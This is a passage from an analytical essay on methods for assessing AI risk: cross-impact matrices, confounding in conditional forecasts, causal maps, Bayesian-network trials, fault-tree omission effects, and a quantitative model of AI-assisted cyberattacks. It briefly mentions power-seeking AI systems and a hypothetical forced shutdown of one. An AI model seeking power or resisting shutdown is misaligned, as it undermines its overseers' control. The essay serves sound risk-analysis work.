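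The clustering could group conditions because their scores were similar, even if they had no tendency to occur together. Emergence contains the three conditions with the highest impact ratings: a fast takeoff (88), an arms race (86) and AI systems that seek power (84). The combination is plausible, but grouping by score would have produced it anyway. In Accelerating Change, governance and safety standards are fairly good despite geopolitical tension, and Kilian and colleagues acknowledge that some of the combinations are less intuitive. The consistency rule in cross-impact balances could have tested these combinations, but volunteers would have had to score 1,962 directed pairs of conditions.

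### Correlations of up to 0.994

Kilian and colleagues also averaged the ratings within each dimension and calculated the correlations between dimensions. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of numbers rise and fall together perfectly, 0 means that they have no linear relationship, and −1 means that they move in perfectly opposite directions. The highest correlation, 0.994, was between the main class of risk and the main technical risk. The correlation between race dynamics and the type of developer was 0.993, and the correlation between risk and governance was −0.76.

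The researchers repeated the calculation for single conditions and drew a network linking those with correlations above 0.6. They concluded that a change in one condition could influence another. For example, a sudden ability to use existing computers more efficiently could affect whether human-level AI arrives. That is quite plausible, but the correlations are not evidence for it because they describe the ratings, not the events.

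Suppose ten experts consider a rival release and a new export rule. Five give each event an 80% chance, the other five give each a 20% chance, and all ten think that neither event affects the other. The correlation between the two sets of ratings is 1. Now suppose that all ten give each event a 50% chance and are sure that the release would trigger the rule. The ratings don't vary between experts, so a correlation cannot detect the link every expert believes in.

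In the first case, the experts might differ in outlook. Someone who has read a lot about sudden, dangerous breakthroughs may give high ratings to a fast takeoff, power-seeking systems and weak governance because the same books and essays describe them together. People who tend to choose high numbers will also do so on unrelated questions, which has a similar effect. Kilian and colleagues found that newcomers to the field gave widely scattered ratings while experts stayed closer to the average, so people did use the scales differently.

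Averaging makes these effects stronger. Suppose half of the variation in each rating comes from the respondent's general outlook and half from the particular question. Two single ratings would then have a correlation of 0.5. Averaging three ratings on each side raises the correlation to 0.75, although nothing about the future has changed, because the question-specific variation partly cancels out.

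Even so, a correlation of 0.994 between dozens of people's answers to different questions would be remarkable. Kilian and colleagues do not state which values they correlated. If they had reduced each dimension to a few summary numbers, very high correlations would be unsurprising. Two sets of three random numbers have a correlation above 0.99 or below −0.99 about one time in eleven. Among the 91 pairs of dimensions, about eight would correlate that strongly by chance.

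The averages are also hard to interpret. One respondent might rate weak, moderate and strong governance at 90, 20 and 10, and another at 10, 20 and 90. Both average 40, although they expect opposite futures. Because a higher governance average doesn't mean better governance, a negative correlation between risk and governance can't show that better governance goes with lower risk.

Kilian and colleagues offered the study as a template for exploring a broad range of futures, and wrote that it did not aim to predict any particular path. It is useful for that kind of exploration. The 14 dimensions would be a good starting list for an assessor worried about coverage, and the scenarios draw attention to outcomes that a team focused on next month's release might ignore. Problems arise when a reader uses the network to decide what to change.

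### Observing a release and choosing one

The impact ratings could mislead a developer in a similar way. Respondents rated the impact of advanced AI at 75 if one laboratory or government controlled it and 40 if it was widely available. People who imagine AI confined to one secret programme may also imagine an arms race, which could account for much of the difference. A developer who overlooked this might take the ratings as an argument for publishing its weights.

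A small example shows how large this error can be. Let C be rapid progress across the AI industry, R the release of a developer's model, and S a surge in attacks. Rapid progress has a 50% chance. The developer releases with a probability of 0.8 if progress is rapid, because it does not want to fall behind, and 0.2 if it is not. The surge has a probability of 0.6 with rapid progress, because attackers can get strong models from many sources, and 0.2 without it. The release itself makes no difference to the attacks. In 100 possible futures, the numbers would be:

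| | Futures | Futures with a surge |
|---|---|---|
| Rapid progress, release | 40 | 24 |
| Rapid progress, no release | 10 | 6 |
| Slower progress, release | 10 | 2 |
| Slower progress, no release | 40 | 8 |

The developer releases in 50 futures, and 26 of them have a surge. It does not release in the other 50, and 14 of them have a surge. So P(S|R) is 0.52 and P(S|not R) is 0.28. An expert who knew all of this would correctly put a strong plus sign in the matrix.

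Now suppose the developer decides to release whatever the rest of the industry does. Its choice does not change the industry's pace, so rapid progress keeps its 50% chance:

P(S|do(R)) = 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.40

The same calculation for do(not R) also gives 0.40. The two kinds of probability differ only in the weight they give to rapid progress. Learning that the developer has released raises the probability of rapid progress from 0.5 to 0.8, and learning that it has not lowers it to 0.2. Choosing to release or wait leaves it at 0.5. An analyst who tested a delay by setting the release to "no" in the matrix would expect the risk of a surge to fall from 40% to 28%, but the developer would bear the cost of the delay without reducing attacks.

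A confounder can also exaggerate a real effect. If the release added ten percentage points to the chance of a surge at either pace of progress, P(S|R) would be 0.62 and P(S|not R) would still be 0.28. The matrix would show a difference of 34 points, of which the release caused only ten.

Forecasters have argued over the same problem in conditional prediction markets, where people bet on an outcome and get their money back unless a stated condition is met. *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of a market on whether there would be a nuclear attack if Hillary Clinton won an election. If Kim Jong-un's hold on power affects both the election and the risk of an attack, the price reflects that common cause as well as anything Clinton would do.

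In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight adds that a decision can reveal what the decision-maker knows or wants. Traders might think that Tesla would do slightly better without Elon Musk and still expect a lower share price if the board chair fired him, because the firing would suggest a personal feud that could damage the company. Similarly, pausing Astra gave outsiders a reason to worry, whereas a release suggests that the developer was satisfied with the safety tests. A forecast of little harm "if the company releases" may therefore depend on the assumption that the company would release only a safe model, so it would be dangerous for the company to treat the forecast as permission to release.

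A commenter on Dynomight's post argued that traders will arrive at the most profitable estimate of the outcome given the action, and that decision-makers should use it. This argument is more convincing when the decision-maker knows everything that influences the decision. In the example, a developer that can see how fast the industry is moving would compare futures with the same pace of progress. If progress is rapid, it would find a 60% chance of a surge with or without a release. An outside panel that can't see the pace, or doesn't know what the developer knows, would still be misled. Dynomight thinks conditional forecasts are worth having, as long as people are as suspicious of them as of any other observed correlation.

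### Why probabilities have no direction

Bayes' rule gives the probability of a cause after its effect has occurred. *Prediction and Explanation in a Postmodern World* writes it as:

P(cause|effect) = P(cause) × P(effect|cause) / P(effect)

The rule applies to any two events, so it also gives the probability of a release given a surge, which in the example is 0.5 × 0.52 / 0.40, or 0.65. A release is 1.3 times as likely given a surge as it is overall (0.65/0.5), and a surge is 1.3 times as likely given a release (0.52/0.40). Because these ratios are always equal, Salo and colleagues can use one factor for each pair of events. For the same reason, the factor cannot show which event caused the other, or whether either did.

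Three different accounts of the release and the surge fit these figures exactly. Rapid progress could cause both, as in the example. The release could cause the surge. Or the surge could come first and lead the developer to release a model that helps defenders, with a probability of 0.65 after a surge and 0.40 without one. The accounts disagree about what the developer can achieve:

| What links the release and the surge | Surge if the developer chooses to release | Surge if it chooses to wait |
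|---|---|---|
| Rapid progress causes both | 40% | 40% |
| The release causes the surge | 52% | 28% |
| The surge causes the release | 40% | 40% |

Dates can rule out the third account. If experts forecast attacks in the six months after a release, those attacks can't have caused it. But dates can't rule out the first account, because a common cause can come before both events. The experts have to state the causal direction themselves, because more conditional probabilities for the same two events won't reveal it.

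### How people judge causes and effects

Tversky and Kahneman reported in 1982 that people thought it more likely that a daughter has blue eyes if her mother does than that a mother has blue eyes if her daughter does. If blue eyes are equally common in both generations, the two probabilities must be equal. Tversky and Kahneman concluded that people find reasoning from cause to effect more natural, and so judge the link in that direction to be stronger. An expert with this tendency would give inconsistent answers to the two halves of a cross-impact matrix.

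Later experiments complicate this. In *Causal Asymmetry in Inductive Judgments* (Fernbach and Darlow, 2009), 180 people answered questions such as how likely a newborn baby is to have a drug addiction if its mother does, and how likely the mother is to have one if her baby does. They did not overestimate how likely an effect was given its cause. Their estimates averaged 72 out of 100, while other answers about the strength of each cause implied 81. Their estimates of how likely a cause was given its effect were about right.

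Fernbach and Darlow think that people underestimated the effects because they neglected alternative causes. When two causes act independently, the probability of the effect is:

P(effect|cause) = w + a − w × a

Here w is the probability that the cause produces the effect by itself, and a is the probability that something else does. Suppose a released model has a 0.2 probability of causing a surge in attacks (w), and other models have a 0.3 probability of causing one (a). An expert asked how likely a surge is if the model is released should answer 0.44, but one who thinks only about the released model would say 0.2. That is lower than the 0.3 chance without a release, so the matrix would show that the release makes a surge less likely.

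*Neglect of Alternative Causes in Predictive but Not Diagnostic Reasoning* reports the same neglect among medical professionals judging psychological disorders, and suggests reducing it by asking questions that run from effect to cause. An assessor could ask, "Attacks have surged. How likely is it that our model was available?" To answer, the experts would have to think about where else the attackers might have got their tools.

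In *Non-Bayesian Inference*, Bes, Sloman and colleagues (2012) held the statistics constant and changed only the causal story. They told 144 students that, for example, muscle tone, magnesium levels and sleep quality were all high in 40% of people, all low in 40%, and mixed in the rest. The students then estimated how likely a person with good sleep was to have good muscle tone. Their estimates were highest when the story made sleep a cause of muscle tone (through magnesium), lower when it made muscle tone a cause of sleep, and lowest when magnesium caused both. The differences were modest, and 57 students hardly distinguished between the three stories.

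This agrees with the general idea behind Tversky and Kahneman's finding, though Bes and colleagues note that another team failed to replicate the specific effect. The low estimates for common causes matter most for a matrix. When an analyst asks for P(S|R), some experts may give the observed probability, while others may lower it because they do not think the release causes the attacks. If the analyst averages their answers, the result may be neither P(S|R) nor P(S|do(R)).

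### Asking about interventions

The obvious remedy is to ask for the probability the decision requires. *Causality* (2018) uses the bets a person would make to distinguish their beliefs after an observation from their beliefs after an intervention. A developer could ask about an intervention like this: "Suppose the board fixes a release date of 1 March for reasons unrelated to rivals' actions or the test results. How likely is a surge in attacks by September? How likely would it be if the board fixed 1 September instead?"

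The experts should hold constant whatever was settled before the decision, such as the model's abilities and the state of the industry in February, and let everything later change in response to the decision. If they also held rivals' later releases constant, they would leave out any attacks that resulted from releases this one provoked. A team can check the answers by asking for the chance of a surge under rapid progress and under slow progress, then averaging the two, weighted by how likely each pace is before the decision. But this check works only for common causes that somebody has thought of.

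The questions are also harder to answer. *Causal Modeling* (2013) distinguishes the usual probability of an effect given its causes from the probability that an event will cause a particular combination of effects. Four possible effects of a release, such as attacks, faster patching, a rival release and a new law, make 16 combinations. The probabilities of these combinations must add up to one, which makes them harder to estimate than ordinary conditional probabilities. Experts also dislike supplying so many numbers. Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, adds that people adapt to an intervention, so the relationships experts learned beforehand may no longer hold. For example, attackers who know a release is coming may wait for it.

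Careful wording of survey questions can't give experts knowledge they don't have. Most of what they know about releases comes from watching companies that chose when to release, so the factors behind that choice confound what they observe. Randomising the timing would remove this confounding, but no developer is likely to do that with a frontier model. A developer could instead randomise which vetted security teams get access first. This would show whether the model helps those teams patch faster, but not how governments or rivals would react to a general release.

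*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round Delphi study from late 2025 in which 272 experts came close to estimating the effect of an intervention. They estimated how severe the harm from 24 AI risks would be by 2030, once assuming that governments and organisations add no new safeguards and once assuming that they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts". Assuming no new safeguards, the experts gave 18 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. With the safeguards, only five risks stayed above 10%, and the estimated chance of catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities fell from 21.5% to 12%.

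The difference may not reflect the effect of the safeguards alone. Saeri and colleagues kept the description short and acknowledge that experts may have imagined different policies. Some may also have pictured a world with more competent governments and less rivalry, which would be safer even without the policies. A developer considering a delay would get a more useful answer by specifying the measure and its date.

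Saeri and colleagues did not ask how the risks affect one another, and they say their categories separate risks that overlap or interact. For instance, an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon could count as both a dangerous capability and a weapons risk. They also warn that readers can't calculate the chance of at least one catastrophe from the separate estimates, because the catastrophes are probably correlated. If the 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. If the same few events accounted for most of the catastrophes, it could be as low as about 22%, just above the figure for the largest single risk. The experts may also be more worried than most of their colleagues, since some volunteered.

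## Causal maps and experiments on whether diagrams improve judgement

Saeri and colleagues asked experts to judge 24 AI risks separately. Organisers can instead ask experts to draw diagrams of how one development leads to another. In *Artificial Canaries*, Cremer and Whittlestone (2021) proposed doing this to find early warning signs, or "canaries", of transformative AI, meaning advances that could change society in large and hard-to-reverse ways.

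### Warning signs for advanced AI

The method starts with an event that worries people. Interviewers ask experts which milestones lie on the way to it, the experts connect the milestones with arrows, and the organisers look for milestones that many others depend on. At a minimum, an arrow from A to B means progress on A allows further progress on B. Experts can use a stricter meaning, such as drawing an arrow only where B is impossible without A.

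Cremer and Whittlestone tried this on high-level machine intelligence, which they define as AI that performs as well as an average adult on the cognitive skills needed for economically relevant tasks. They took the milestones from Cremer's earlier interviews with 25 experts in computer science, neuroscience and other fields, who had named the main limitations of the machine learning of the time. They turned each limitation into an ability that AI would have to gain, and the paper lists 34, from grammar to common sense. Cremer and Whittlestone then drew the arrows themselves, so the connections reflect the knowledge of only two people. They describe the map as far from definitive.

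They picked out three milestones as candidate canaries:

- **Representations that allow variable binding:** the ability to break an input into separate, abstract parts and attach symbols to them. They thought grammar, mathematical reasoning and flexible memory all depended on it.
- **Flexible memory:** the ability to store knowledge, recognise when it applies and reuse it in new tasks.
- **Positing unobservables:** the ability to reason about things that a scene does not show directly, such as people's intentions.

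AI has since passed several of the milestones that were supposed to follow. By late 2026 AI systems could write fluent prose and answer questions about long texts, and had proved theorems that had been open for decades. It is less clear whether and when the canaries appeared. Nobody set a test for variable binding in 2021, so nobody can say when AI achieved it or whether it came before mathematical reasoning. A large network may have learned such representations during training, or it may do mathematics in some other way. Flexible memory is also open to dispute. A model can store knowledge in files and search them later, but a critic could reply that the model itself has learned nothing. A regulator watching for these canaries would therefore not have known when to act.

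Their other example is hypothetical but closer to a societal consequence. Organisers would ask people who run online political campaigns what technical limits hold them back. If the answer were that voters stop chatting when they realise they are talking to a bot, language experts would map the abilities that a more convincing bot needs, and regulators would watch the central ones. Chatbots now converse well enough that this limit has largely gone, but elections have not necessarily become easier to swing. The map covers only what bots can do, and Cremer and Whittlestone note that researchers dispute how much past algorithmic campaigns affected elections.

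### Counting arrows

A milestone with many outgoing arrows is a sensible place to start looking for canaries, but the number of arrows depends on how finely the mappers divide the milestones. Cremer and Whittlestone explain five arrows from flexible memory. One goes to learning from constantly changing data and another to learning continually, and they justify both in the same sentence. If they had treated these as one ability, flexible memory would have had four arrows.

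Counting also ignores indirect effects. The map has an arrow from compact representations to flexible memory. If flexible memory is impossible without compact representations, so is everything that requires flexible memory, but this arrow adds only one to the count for compact representations. Cremer and Whittlestone partly allow for this by also looking for bottlenecks, milestones that control the only route to something important.

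A third weakness is that a plain arrow doesn't show how large an effect is. Suppose a release makes each of five minor harms 10 percentage points more likely, and each would cost $1 million. Suppose also that a theft of the model's weights makes a single disaster 10 points more likely, and the disaster would cost $100 million. The release has five arrows and adds $0.5 million to the expected losses, while the theft has one arrow and adds $10 million. Enzer's row totals for cross-impact matrices included the strength of each influence, but not the cost of its result. Preventing a development with many arrows may also achieve little if something else, such as a rival's model, could produce the same results.

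### Drawing a map as a group

Cremer and Whittlestone suggest two ways for a group to produce a causal map. After some instruction, each expert can draw a map alone and then join a mediated discussion that produces a shared one. Or the group can build one map together from the start, settling disagreements by argument and, if that fails, by majority vote. They prefer a joint map for the election example because it requires knowledge from several disciplines, and a mediator can keep people from making judgements outside their own field.

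Separate maps show who believed what before the discussion. An arrow that nine out of ten experts drew alone has better support than one that a confident speaker proposed and nobody opposed. However, a vote discards the minority's arrows, which might include an important one. The organisers could keep these arrows on the map and write the vote next to each, in line with the advice to mark uncertainties from Cremer and Whittlestone, who would rather monitor a few false canaries than miss a real one.

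Cremer and Whittlestone also advise asking people only about what they know. A machine-learning researcher can describe the limits of the methods they use daily much better than the path to human-level AI. For a model release, this would mean asking security teams how long customers take to install patches, and asking former officials what has prompted governments to act. But Cremer and Whittlestone worry that a detailed map of milestones could help researchers reach them sooner, and a detailed map of attack routes would similarly help attackers.

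They acknowledge that a wrong map could waste resources. They expect structured group work to be wrong less often than scholars' individual guesses, but they did not test this.

### Teams that built Bayesian networks

Korb, Nyberg and colleagues (2020), in *Individuals vs. BARD*, ran a randomised trial of group diagrams. BARD is a web tool they developed with funding from an American intelligence research agency. Its users study a problem, choose variables, draw arrows, enter probabilities, explore scenarios and write a report. At each step they must publish their own work before seeing anyone else's. This resembles a Delphi panel without fixed rounds.

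The trial began with 256 adults, recruited mainly through Monash University in Australia. Korb and colleagues assigned 198 of them to teams of six to nine that used BARD, and 58 to work alone with Google's office software. The team members took a two-hour online course. The people working alone received a general guide to good reasoning and could attend webinars on calculating probabilities by hand, which was in principle enough to solve every problem.

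The experiment used three problems over five weeks. The first, on smoking and cancer, was like a textbook exercise. The second tested whether people can reason about competing causes. Suppose there is a 10% chance that attackers used a developer's model and, independently, a 10% chance that they used a rival's. Either model would be enough for a break-in, and nothing else could cause one. After a break-in, the chance that they used the developer's model rises to about 53%. If investigators then discover that the attackers used the rival's model, it drops back to 10%, because the rival's model fully explains the break-in. People often fail to lower their estimate enough.

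The third problem involved evidence that was not independent. If two safety teams test a model with the same flawed software, the second team's reassuring result adds less evidence than it seems to.

Markers gave points for correct probabilities and for specific observations, such as that one source was more reliable than another. The average scores were:

| Problem | People working alone | BARD teams | Maximum |
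|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking and cancer | 3.5 | 7.4 | 13 |
| Competing causes, part 1 | 4.1 | 8.4 | 18 |
| Competing causes, part 2 | 2.8 | 9.8 | 16 |
| Dependent evidence, part 1 | 2.2 | 5.0 | 22 |
| Dependent evidence, part 2 | 3.0 | 5.4 | 16 |

Korb and colleagues measured the effect as the difference between the average scores, divided by the standard deviation of scores among people working alone. It was 1.6 for the first problem, 2.2 for the second and 1.4 for the third. These are very large effects for a reasoning aid. For comparison, Korb and colleagues cite a review in which the best university courses on argument diagramming had an effect of about 0.6 on critical thinking.

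About half the participants dropped out, at similar rates in both conditions. The markers could usually recognise a BARD report by its format, so Korb and colleagues disguised some reports as coming from the other condition and found no sign that the format affected the marks.

A bigger problem is that the trial compared groups with diagrams to individuals without them, and some of the effect must come from working in a group. About five people per team took part each week. If five people work separately and submit only their best report, it will score on average about 1.2 standard deviations above a typical individual's, assuming roughly bell-shaped scores. Real groups do not always recognise their best report, but a group could still achieve much of the effect without a diagram. Korb and colleagues think it highly unlikely that groups with ordinary software would have beaten the BARD teams.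 They may well be right, but that would not show how much the diagram contributed.

*Widening Access to Bayesian Problem Solving*, an earlier experiment published by Cruz and colleagues in 2020, is more useful here because every participant worked alone. According to Korb and colleagues, BARD users earned 48% of the available points and word processor users earned 32%, an effect size of 0.8. The BARD users also had more training and a report template, so this experiment doesn't isolate the diagram's effect either. They scored higher than the later BARD teams, who earned 41%, probably because they worked in a laboratory and received bonuses for good answers.

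All the problems had known answers, and the texts supplied the probabilities, so participants did not have to estimate anything from experience and had little need to think of causes the texts left out. Korb and colleagues compare a Bayesian network to a calculator, which gives the right total only if people enter the right numbers. The trial is therefore good evidence that people who build such networks draw more coherent conclusions from the information they have, but not that they would find better information.

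### A car that won't start

A clear diagram can also make people overlook what it leaves out. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) reports the classic experiment, which used a fault tree, a diagram that works backwards from a failure to its possible causes, for a car that won't start. The full version had six main branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief) and a seventh for all other problems. Some students saw a version without three of the six main branches. Everyone estimated how many out of 100 starting failures fell under each branch.

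People who noticed the gaps should have moved the missing causes into "all other problems". Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, give the results for students and for professional mechanics with about 15 years of experience on average:

| Who saw the diagram, and what was missing | "Other" in the full diagram | "Other" in the shortened diagram | What "other" should have been |
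|---|---|---|---|
| Students: starting, ignition and mischief | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Students: battery, fuel and engine | 7.8% | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics: starting, ignition and mischief | 6.0% | 21.5% | 44.1% |

Students who did not see the starting, ignition and mischief branches should have added 39 percentage points to "other" but added only six. They spread the rest across the branches they could see, and the battery's share rose from 26% to 43%. In a second experiment, people who saw a shortened diagram also thought a car was less likely to fail to start, whatever the cause.

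Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive as the students. This seems a little harsh, since the mechanics transferred about 40% of the missing share and the students in the same condition only 16%. But the comparison is rough, with 13 mechanics in one group and 16 in the other, and even the mechanics left out more than half of the missing share.

In a release assessment, the board of an AI company might see a map with branches for attackers, defenders and rivals, plus a small box for everything else. If the missing branches accounted for 40% of the likely harm and the board members reacted like the students, they would add about six percentage points to the small box. They would then overestimate the share of harm from the visible branches, and might also underestimate the total.

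The way a diagram divides up causes affects judgement too. In *Fault Trees*, people gave a branch more importance when the diagram split it in two. Splitting "attacks" into "ransomware" and "espionage" could therefore make attacks look more important, and it would also increase the number of arrows counted for the release.

What to do about gaps in a diagram depends on why people miss them. Russo and Kolzow (1994) tested three explanations in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*. People may not think of causes they can't see (availability). They may fit a missing cause into a remaining branch, for instance by counting a faulty starter as a battery problem (ambiguity). Or they may trust that whoever drew the diagram included everything important (credibility). An assessor could address availability by having readers write their own lists before they see the map, ambiguity by defining each branch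 precisely, and credibility by stating which areas nobody has examined.

An assessment can also include every event but miss a link between them. Slovic and colleagues mention the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, where one fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems because their electrical cables ran close together. Anyone who listed all five systems but treated their failures as independent would have greatly overestimated the plant's safety.

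These results do not show that diagrams are worse than checklists, because no participant worked from a plain list. A list that omitted the ignition system would probably mislead people in much the same way. The participants also judged diagrams that other people had drawn. Cremer and Whittlestone's procedure has experts name milestones before anyone draws a map, and BARD requires users to publish their own variables first. Both steps give some protection to the people who make the map, but not to a regulator who sees only the finished version.

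### Choosing which events to watch

In *Conditional Trees*, a report for the Forecasting Research Institute, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) looked for the near-term events that would be most informative about a distant risk. They used a simplified Bayesian network that starts with a forecast of the distant outcome and adds earlier events, each of which would raise or lower that forecast. The outcome was human extinction because of AI by 2100, and they defined extinction as a population below 5,000.

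Interviewers spoke for about an hour each with 21 experts on AI or related risks and three superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate short-term forecasts. They asked for events that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would substantially change the person's estimate of the risk. Staff then wrote 75 questions precise enough for someone to settle later.

Some questions lost part of their meaning when they were made precise. One expert wanted to know whether AI systems would help to develop AI systems by 2026. For a "yes", the final question required two of three things: AI-written review articles in respected journals, commercial apps written entirely by AI, and a survey in which mechanical engineers reported that they could not do their research without AI. A "yes" would show that AI had become useful, but would provide very little evidence about whether it was speeding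 up its own development.

The researchers then measured how much each question would reduce a forecaster's uncertainty, on average. If C is the near-term event and U the outcome, the share of the uncertainty that the answer removes can be written as:

1 − [P(C) × H(P(U|C)) + P(not C) × H(P(U|not C))] / H(P(U)), where H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

H measures uncertainty. It is 0 when the probability is 0 or 1 and largest when the probability is 0.5. Suppose a forecaster gives a major attack on hospitals a 10% chance, and a rival has a 50% chance of releasing its model. A release would raise the forecaster's estimate to 16%, and no release would lower it to 4%. Finding out whether the rival releases its model would remove about 6.5% of the uncertainty. Finding out whether a different event happens, one that would raise the estimate to 60% but has only a 1% chance, would remove only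 about 2.4%, because that event almost certainly won't happen.

Eight superforecasters rated 13 questions from the interviews, and most of them also rated ten popular questions about AI from forecasting websites. Nine of the 13 interview questions scored higher than all ten popular ones. Among questions due by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.025). For questions due between 2050 and 2070, the ratio was eleven, but with so few forecasters the difference could be due to chance.

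The forecasting websites were fairly easy to beat, because people who post questions there usually choose topics that interest them and are not trying to find clues about extinction. The comparison also doesn't show that the tree helped, because nobody interviewed similar experts without one. An hour with an expert might produce better questions than a website even if the interviewer draws no tree. There is some evidence that the interviews improved coverage, since a staff member judged that 17 of their 31 ideas about AI alignment were mostly or entirely missing from the websites.

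The ratings also depended strongly on who gave them. Superforecasters put the chance of extinction at 0.25% on average, and experts put it at about 17%. The experts' most informative question was whether there would still be no aligned general AI by 2070. Learning the answer would remove about 15% of the experts' uncertainty but only 0.4% of the superforecasters'. Even within a group, one person's strong opinion could push a question to the top of the ranking. A developer that used this measure to decide what to monitor after a release would need ratings from people who disagree about the danger.

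An informative event isn't necessarily a cause. McCaslin and colleagues did not ask for causal links, so the tree is much more useful for deciding what to watch than for deciding what to do. Both groups thought it would be quite informative to learn that developers had been forced to shut down an AI system because it was seeking power, but the shutdown, like the pause of Astra, would be a sign of danger and not its cause.

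Like the experts who filled in early cross-impact matrices, the superforecasters often gave conditional probabilities that were too high to be consistent with their other estimates, and the survey software prompted them to revise. If skilled forecasters make this mistake with one pair of events, a team filling in a large network should expect to make it often and should have software check every entry.

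Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), a series of questions on a public forecasting website, lets anyone forecast four of the most informative events and the risk of extinction given each. Once it is known which of the events due by 2030 happened, the researchers could ask the original forecasters to estimate the risk again. This would show whether people change their minds as much as they expected to, but not whether either estimate was accurate.

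### From test problems to real releases

The BARD results should apply best to the parts of a release assessment that resemble the problems BARD used. If a developer's team has two test reports and agrees on their error rates but not on the conclusion, a network would probably help the team combine the reports correctly. It would help less with predicting how a foreign government will react, because the team has to supply both the causes and the numbers.

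The fault-tree results may apply even more strongly to AI than to cars. Students had probably heard of ignition trouble, yet they overlooked it when it was left off the diagram. Nobody has comparable experience of frontier AI releases, so readers are even less likely to notice a gap. However, board members about to make an important decision might check a diagram more carefully than students filling in a questionnaire.

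None of these experiments measured accuracy about real events. A better experiment would give teams of equal size the same information about a planned release and assign each team a checklist, a causal map or a Bayesian network. Each team would record dated forecasts and a list of expected consequences. A year later, judges who did not know which method each team had used would compare these with what had happened. With 25 teams per method, the experiment would have about an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two methods with an effect size of 0.8, as in the earlier BARD trial, but only about a 30% chance of detecting one half that size. It would also have to cover several releases, because a single unexpected event could favour one method by chance.

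## Causal risk models of AI-enabled cyberattacks

Causal modelling of AI risk is most developed for cyberattacks that use AI. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) defines risk modelling as two linked tasks: tracing the causal steps from a hazard to a harm, and estimating how likely and how harmful each path is. A causal map without numbers covers only the first task, and a benchmark score covers neither because it measures an AI system's capabilities, which are a source of risk rather than the risk itself.

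A team at SaferAI, a research organisation, has developed a six-step method for modelling AI risks quantitatively. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) sets out the steps. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) applies them to nine kinds of attack to estimate how much more damage attackers would do each year if they used AI.

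### From a scenario to an annual loss

The team first chose scenarios, each combining an attacker, a target and a method of attack. Attackers range from hobbyists to the best cyber units of leading states. Short lists of attackers, targets and methods gave about 560 combinations. The team kept those that were realistic, had happened often and left room for AI to help, and dropped near-duplicates. The final nine include invoice fraud by amateurs, ransomware against small and large firms, sabotage of electricity companies, and espionage against a weapons manufacturer.

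In the second step, the team breaks each scenario into four factors:

expected annual damage = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

It then splits the probability of success into stages taken from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics, and includes only the stages where failure would stop the attack.

The third step is to estimate a baseline, meaning the damage in a world where AI gives attackers no useful help. The team used industry reports and past cases, and a cybersecurity expert reviewed each model. For ransomware against small firms, the stages that could fail were:

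| What the attacker has to do | Most likely chance of success | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Get into the network | 60% | 25–90% |
| Run malicious code | 50% | 20–90% |
| Gain administrator rights | 70% | 25–90% |
| Find the valuable systems and files | 85% | 70–95% |
| Move to other machines | 65% | 50–80% |
| Collect the data | 90% | 75–95% |
| Keep remote control | 90% | 80–100% |
| Copy the data out | 85% | 70–90% |
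| Encrypt the victim's files | 80% | 60–90% |

Multiplying the middle column gives a 6.4% chance that an attempt succeeds. If ten criminal groups each make 200 attempts a year, 128 succeed. Each success costs the victim about $0.8 million, mostly in recovery and lost business, so the baseline loss is about $102 million a year.

In the fourth step, the team linked each factor to a measurement of AI ability, using the benchmarks Cybench (a set of hacking puzzles) and BountyBench (a set of real software flaws). BountyBench is a natural guide to how well AI would help someone get into a network. Neither benchmark measures skill at negotiating a ransom, but the team chose Cybench for that factor because some of its puzzles involve cryptography, and better encryption might strengthen the criminals' position.

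The fifth step is expert elicitation, in which the team describes a benchmark task and asks experts what value a factor would take if attackers had an AI that could solve that task and every easier one. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts the team approached did this for the small-firm ransomware scenario. Each had to make 50 estimates (ten factors at five levels of AI ability), give a range and a reason for each, then discuss them with the others and revise. Doing this for all nine scenarios would have taken too long, so the team had Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulate five experts for the other eight, which raises the same doubts as the simulated panel on German energy.

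The last step is a simulation. In each run, the program picks one expert, draws a value for every factor from that expert's range, and multiplies the values. Over many runs, this produces a distribution of expected annual losses.

### How much AI adds

In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI systems of October 2025 raised expected damage above the baseline. Expected damage from invoice fraud by amateurs rose the most, because AI can write personalised emails and research their recipients. The estimated damage was even higher for a hypothetical AI that could solve all the tasks in both benchmarks.

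For small-firm ransomware, the simulated experts' estimates peaked at $103 million a year with the AI of 2025 and at $196 million with the hypothetical AI, an increase of 90%. Both figures are peaks of skewed distributions, so they are not comparable with the $102 million baseline, which is a simple product of best guesses. The human experts expected much larger increases over the baseline than the simulated ones did, in some cases more than ten times as large.

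The ranges are also wide. With the AI of 2025, 90% of the simulated losses fell between about $9 million and $1.75 billion, a 200-fold spread. A regulator with a limit of $500 million could not tell whether this scenario exceeds it. The estimated increase in losses from one level of AI to the next is probably more reliable than the estimate for either level, because an expert who overestimates the number of gangs is likely to do so at both. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers and recommend using the models for comparisons, such as deciding which risks to deal with first.

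Which of the four factors contributed most to the increase depended on the scenario, but it was never the number of attempts per attacker. The team compared the factors by their logarithms, which add up when the factors multiply. Suppose AI multiplies the number of attackers by 1.5, attempts by 1.2, the chance of success by 2 and the damage by 1.1. Total damage then rises almost fourfold, and the higher chance of success accounts for about half of the increase. In this case, a developer would do more good by making attacks less likely to succeed than by deterring new attackers.

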